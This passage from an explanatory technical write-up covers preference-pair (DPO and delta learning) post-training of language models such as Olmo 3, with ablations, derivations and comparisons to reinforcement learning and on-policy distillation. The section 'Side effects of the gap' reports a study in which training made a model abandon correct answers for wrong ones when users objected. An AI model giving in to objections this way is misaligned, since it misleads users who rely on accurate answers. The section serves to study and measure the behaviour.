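| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement in programming. On AIME 2025, it contributed 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained by step 750, but reinforcement learning added more than 4.5 further points by step 2,300, and the gains had not levelled off. DPO also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning more than reversed this decline.

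The gains are larger than the noise in the tests. When one model was evaluated repeatedly, its scores typically varied by about half a point on AIME 2024 and 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench. However, the team used its test suite to choose the learning rate and the number of pairs, so the scores after DPO may be slightly too high.

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning made training on preference pairs unnecessary. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without DPO first.

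| Training after fine-tuning | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly the sum, so the model seems to have learned mostly different things from the two stages. The DPO model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so DPO had done more than make the model give its existing correct answers more often.

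The preference pairs included text from a stronger model, which reinforcement learning did not have, so this was not a direct comparison of the algorithms. The scores also come from single runs, and a much longer reinforcement learning run might have closed the gap. For a developer with a limited budget, though, the result favours keeping the pair stage. That stage took only about 1,200 updates on existing responses, while reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model took six days even with improved software.

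DPO training allowed sequences of up to about 16,000 tokens for the smaller model and 8,000 for the larger one, although both can generate up to 32,000. Cutting off a response does less harm to these preference labels than to a verifier's labels, because they depend on which model wrote the text, even when the final answer is missing.

### Why a pair can teach when imitation does not

Fine-tuning a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen responses, is much stronger, averaging 83.2 on these tests, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its responses were still weaker than the examples Olmo had already been trained on.

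A short derivation shows why the pairs could help anyway. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R writes every rejected one. If we see two responses, a and b, without their labels, the probability that a is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for DPO's ideal model gives

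$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Imitation aims at p_C itself. DPO starts from the reference model and changes it in the direction that leads from R to C.

Suppose the reference model makes a certain kind of mistake in 10% of its responses, C in 20% and R in 60%, and C and R differ in no other way. Imitating C would raise the model's rate to 20%. In the DPO formula, the ratio of C's probability to R's is 0.2/0.6 for responses with the mistake and 0.8/0.4 for those without it. With beta at 1, the odds of the mistake fall to a sixth, and its rate falls from 10% to about 2%, lower than the rate of either C or R. A smaller beta would lower the rate further.

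In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per response, and they trained it on responses that had fewer.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
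| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned to write more sections, even though the examples it learned from had fewer sections than it already wrote. The pairs didn't show how many sections were too many, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

The method also worked on a full training recipe. The Tülu 3 team had used GPT-4o to compare responses from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but no judge. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always treated the larger model's response as the better one. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. When GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, it agreed with the original labels 80.5%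 of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

They also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier, in which each model is a direction and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. The average update is proportional to the difference between the teachers' directions, so errors the teachers share cancel. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is agreement with the truth and the second is a shared error. A student at (0.8, 0.6) is right 79.5% of the time, and teachers at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.95) are right 70.5% and 59.7% of the time. Adding the better teacher's direction to the student's lowers the student's accuracy to 75%. Adding the difference between the teachers, (0.3, −0.15), raises it to 87.6%.

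Adding that difference four times happens to remove the error, but adding it more times lowers the student's accuracy again, towards 85%. The proof likewise guarantees an improvement only for a suitable length of training. In the Olmo experiments, scores on ZebraLogic and AlpacaEval stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs.

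### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on preference pairs from 21 combinations of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse than before. Both responses lost probability during training, and Tülu was probably learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

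The Olmo team had a similar problem making pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without a separate chain of thought. It updated an older recipe with stronger models and a stronger judge, but the average score did not improve. Nearly all the responses were good, so the pairs had little contrast. Adding weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining both kinds gave 60.4.

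*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tested how the capability gap between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses affects reasoning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on pairs from 16,500 maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter model from the s1 family wrote every rejected response, while the model that wrote the chosen responses varied from 4 to 49 billion parameters. Using a stronger model for the chosen responses hardly improved results in maths, but steadily improved them in science and programming, which were not in the training data. The researchers suggest that the trained model was already too good at maths to gain much.

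DPO improved the student by similar amounts whether it used unchecked pairs from the two weakest s1 models or DeepSeek-R1 responses that a verifier had sorted into right and wrong. Imitation helped only with the DeepSeek-R1 responses.

Another of their experiments tested whether the pairs need correct labels. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and the researchers paired right and wrong answers in every combination, using the same 3,500 problems. The student's maths score was about 71.1% before training. It rose to 73.0% when right answers were preferred to wrong ones, to 71.9% when wrong answers were preferred to other wrong ones, and slightly even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones.

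Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That explanation fits the pairs in which both answers were right or both wrong, but it fits the reversed pairs less well, because solutions with wrong answers probably have worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from a general effect of DPO on this model, or from noise, since the differences are only one or two points. Reversing the labels did make the student worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments, where a strong and a weak model wrote the responses.

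Scores can help a developer choose among such pairs. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning in each response, then kept the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on these gave about the same results as training on all 16,500, and the difference in how well each step followed from the last was the most reliable guide for choosing pairs. A comparison with 5,000 random pairs would show how much the ratings contributed, since any 5,000 pairs might have been enough.

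### Side effects of the gap

DPO can amplify any consistent difference between a strong and a weak model, not just the difference in quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They asked models 1,000 factual questions and objected to each correct answer with messages such as "That's wrong!" Olmo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Reinforcement learning did not undo the change.

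Most of the increase came from the delta learning pairs. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing them cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. We would expect this from the derivation above, since the reward there is also a log ratio between the two teachers.

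The training data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour, so a developer could not have found it by reading the pairs. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Six other preference losses caused at least as much of the behaviour as DPO, while training the model to imitate the chosen responses caused less than half the increase. As a precaution, developers can test both teachers for unwanted behaviour before generating any pairs. Blank and colleagues did not test the reasoning version of Olmo, but its pairs come from the same two models with their reasoning switched on.

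### Pairs that shorten reasoning

A developer can also use pairs to teach qualities that a right-or-wrong verifier does not measure, such as brevity. Suppose all eight of a model's answers to a problem are correct but range from 2,000 to 9,000 tokens. Neither GRPO nor right-wrong pairing can use such a problem, but a developer can still form a pair by preferring the shortest answer to a longer one. In 2025, Moonshot AI used pairs of this kind to shorten the reasoning of its Kimi k1.5 model, with the shortest correct solution as the chosen response and longer ones as the rejected.

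Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO also encourages the early-stopping shortcut described earlier, and length-normalised DPO removes that shortcut. With either loss, the developer should measure the pass rate on hard problems separately, because the shortest correct answer may omit a check that other problems need.

Ettinger and colleagues wanted to stop DPO from making Olmo 3 Instruct's responses longer. Larger models tend to write more, and in a fifth of the delta learning pairs the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. They filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs, keeping only those whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model's responses became much shorter, and its scores on AIME and MATH fell compared with training on unfiltered pairs.

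After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on the filtered pairs performed better. The team suspects this is because reinforcement learning limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can do more within that limit. If so, the advantage might disappear with a higher limit. The report doesn't give average response lengths from before and after the filtering, so it is unclear how many tokens the filtering saved in return for the lost accuracy.

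### Agents that search the web

An agent's response can be even longer, because it includes searches and their results as well as reasoning. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent entirely on fixed data. Stronger models first produced 33,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's reasoning, searches and final answer. After supervised fine-tuning on these, the agent wrote several trajectories for each new task, and a language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst and kept only pairs with a real difference in score, which left about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

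The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained with online reinforcement learning. GAIA covers general assistant tasks, the two BrowseComp tests cover facts that are hard to find, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
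| WebExplorer 8B, with RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepDive 9B, fine-tuning only | – | 15.7 | 5.6 | – |
| DeepDive 9B, with RL | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, fine-tuning only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker's results are good for its size, but most of its ability came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO added 2 to 4 points on these tests. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to DeepDive and 7 to 16 points to WebSailor-v2, so its value seems to depend heavily on the model and how the developers run it. The agents also learned from different data, so a fair test would start from OffSeeker's fine-tuned model and compare DPO with a full reinforcement learning run on the same tasks.

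Cost is the stronger argument for fixed pairs. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO took 20 to 30 minutes each and used about $350 of web searches. They put the search cost of training at more than $4,300 for DeepDive and zero for OffSeeker. That zero excludes the searches needed to generate the trajectories, but a developer pays for those once and can reuse the data for any number of training runs.

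The published loss for agent trajectories uses the log-probability of the whole trajectory, including search results that the agent did not write. Lowering the probability of a web page teaches the agent nothing about searching, so developers should leave these tokens out of the sum. Credit assignment is also harder, because the training tasks took an average of 11 tool calls and one score for the whole trajectory does not show which search went wrong.

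### Specialist teachers and on-policy distillation

Published recipes changed again in 2026. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the standard open recipe of 2024 as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Xiaomi introduced this technique, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash.

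The developer starts from one fine-tuned model and makes a copy for each domain, such as maths or programming. Each copy becomes a specialist through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Then a single student model writes its own responses, and the specialist for that domain calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

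If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the signal is +0.7. A developer can use these numbers in place of the advantages in GRPO's loss.

This avoids two of the main weaknesses of offline DPO, because the samples are fresh and every token gets its own signal. In the earlier ten-step solution, a good teacher would probably give a low probability to the token where the minus sign was dropped and a high probability to most of the tokens in the six correct steps before it. But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, and the teacher can be wrong. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a developer usually cannot get for a closed model.

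Distillation of this kind is closely related to delta learning. If the reference model writes the rejected responses and beta is 1, the formula for the ideal model reduces to p_C, so the target of DPO would be the model that writes the chosen responses. On-policy distillation has the same target but uses the teacher's probabilities directly, so it doesn't need pairs. Pairs remain useful when the developer has a teacher's text but not its probabilities, or when no available teacher is better than the student.

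Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use the new technique, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)* gives a recipe for running it with the company's open training software. The outline has no separate stage for preference pairs. Developers may still use pairs when training the specialists, which Lambert says they do with older kinds of recipe. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (December 2026) still named preference training as one of the three main post-training methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

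Far more computation now goes into reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. Lambert puts the figure at more than 170% for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, and at roughly 400% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released a month later. The Inkling figure is an estimate because Thinking Machines did not say how many GPUs it used for pre-training.

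Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their models. Lambert says the latest GPT models also use multi-teacher distillation, but outsiders cannot easily check this or find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still train their reasoning models on preference pairs.
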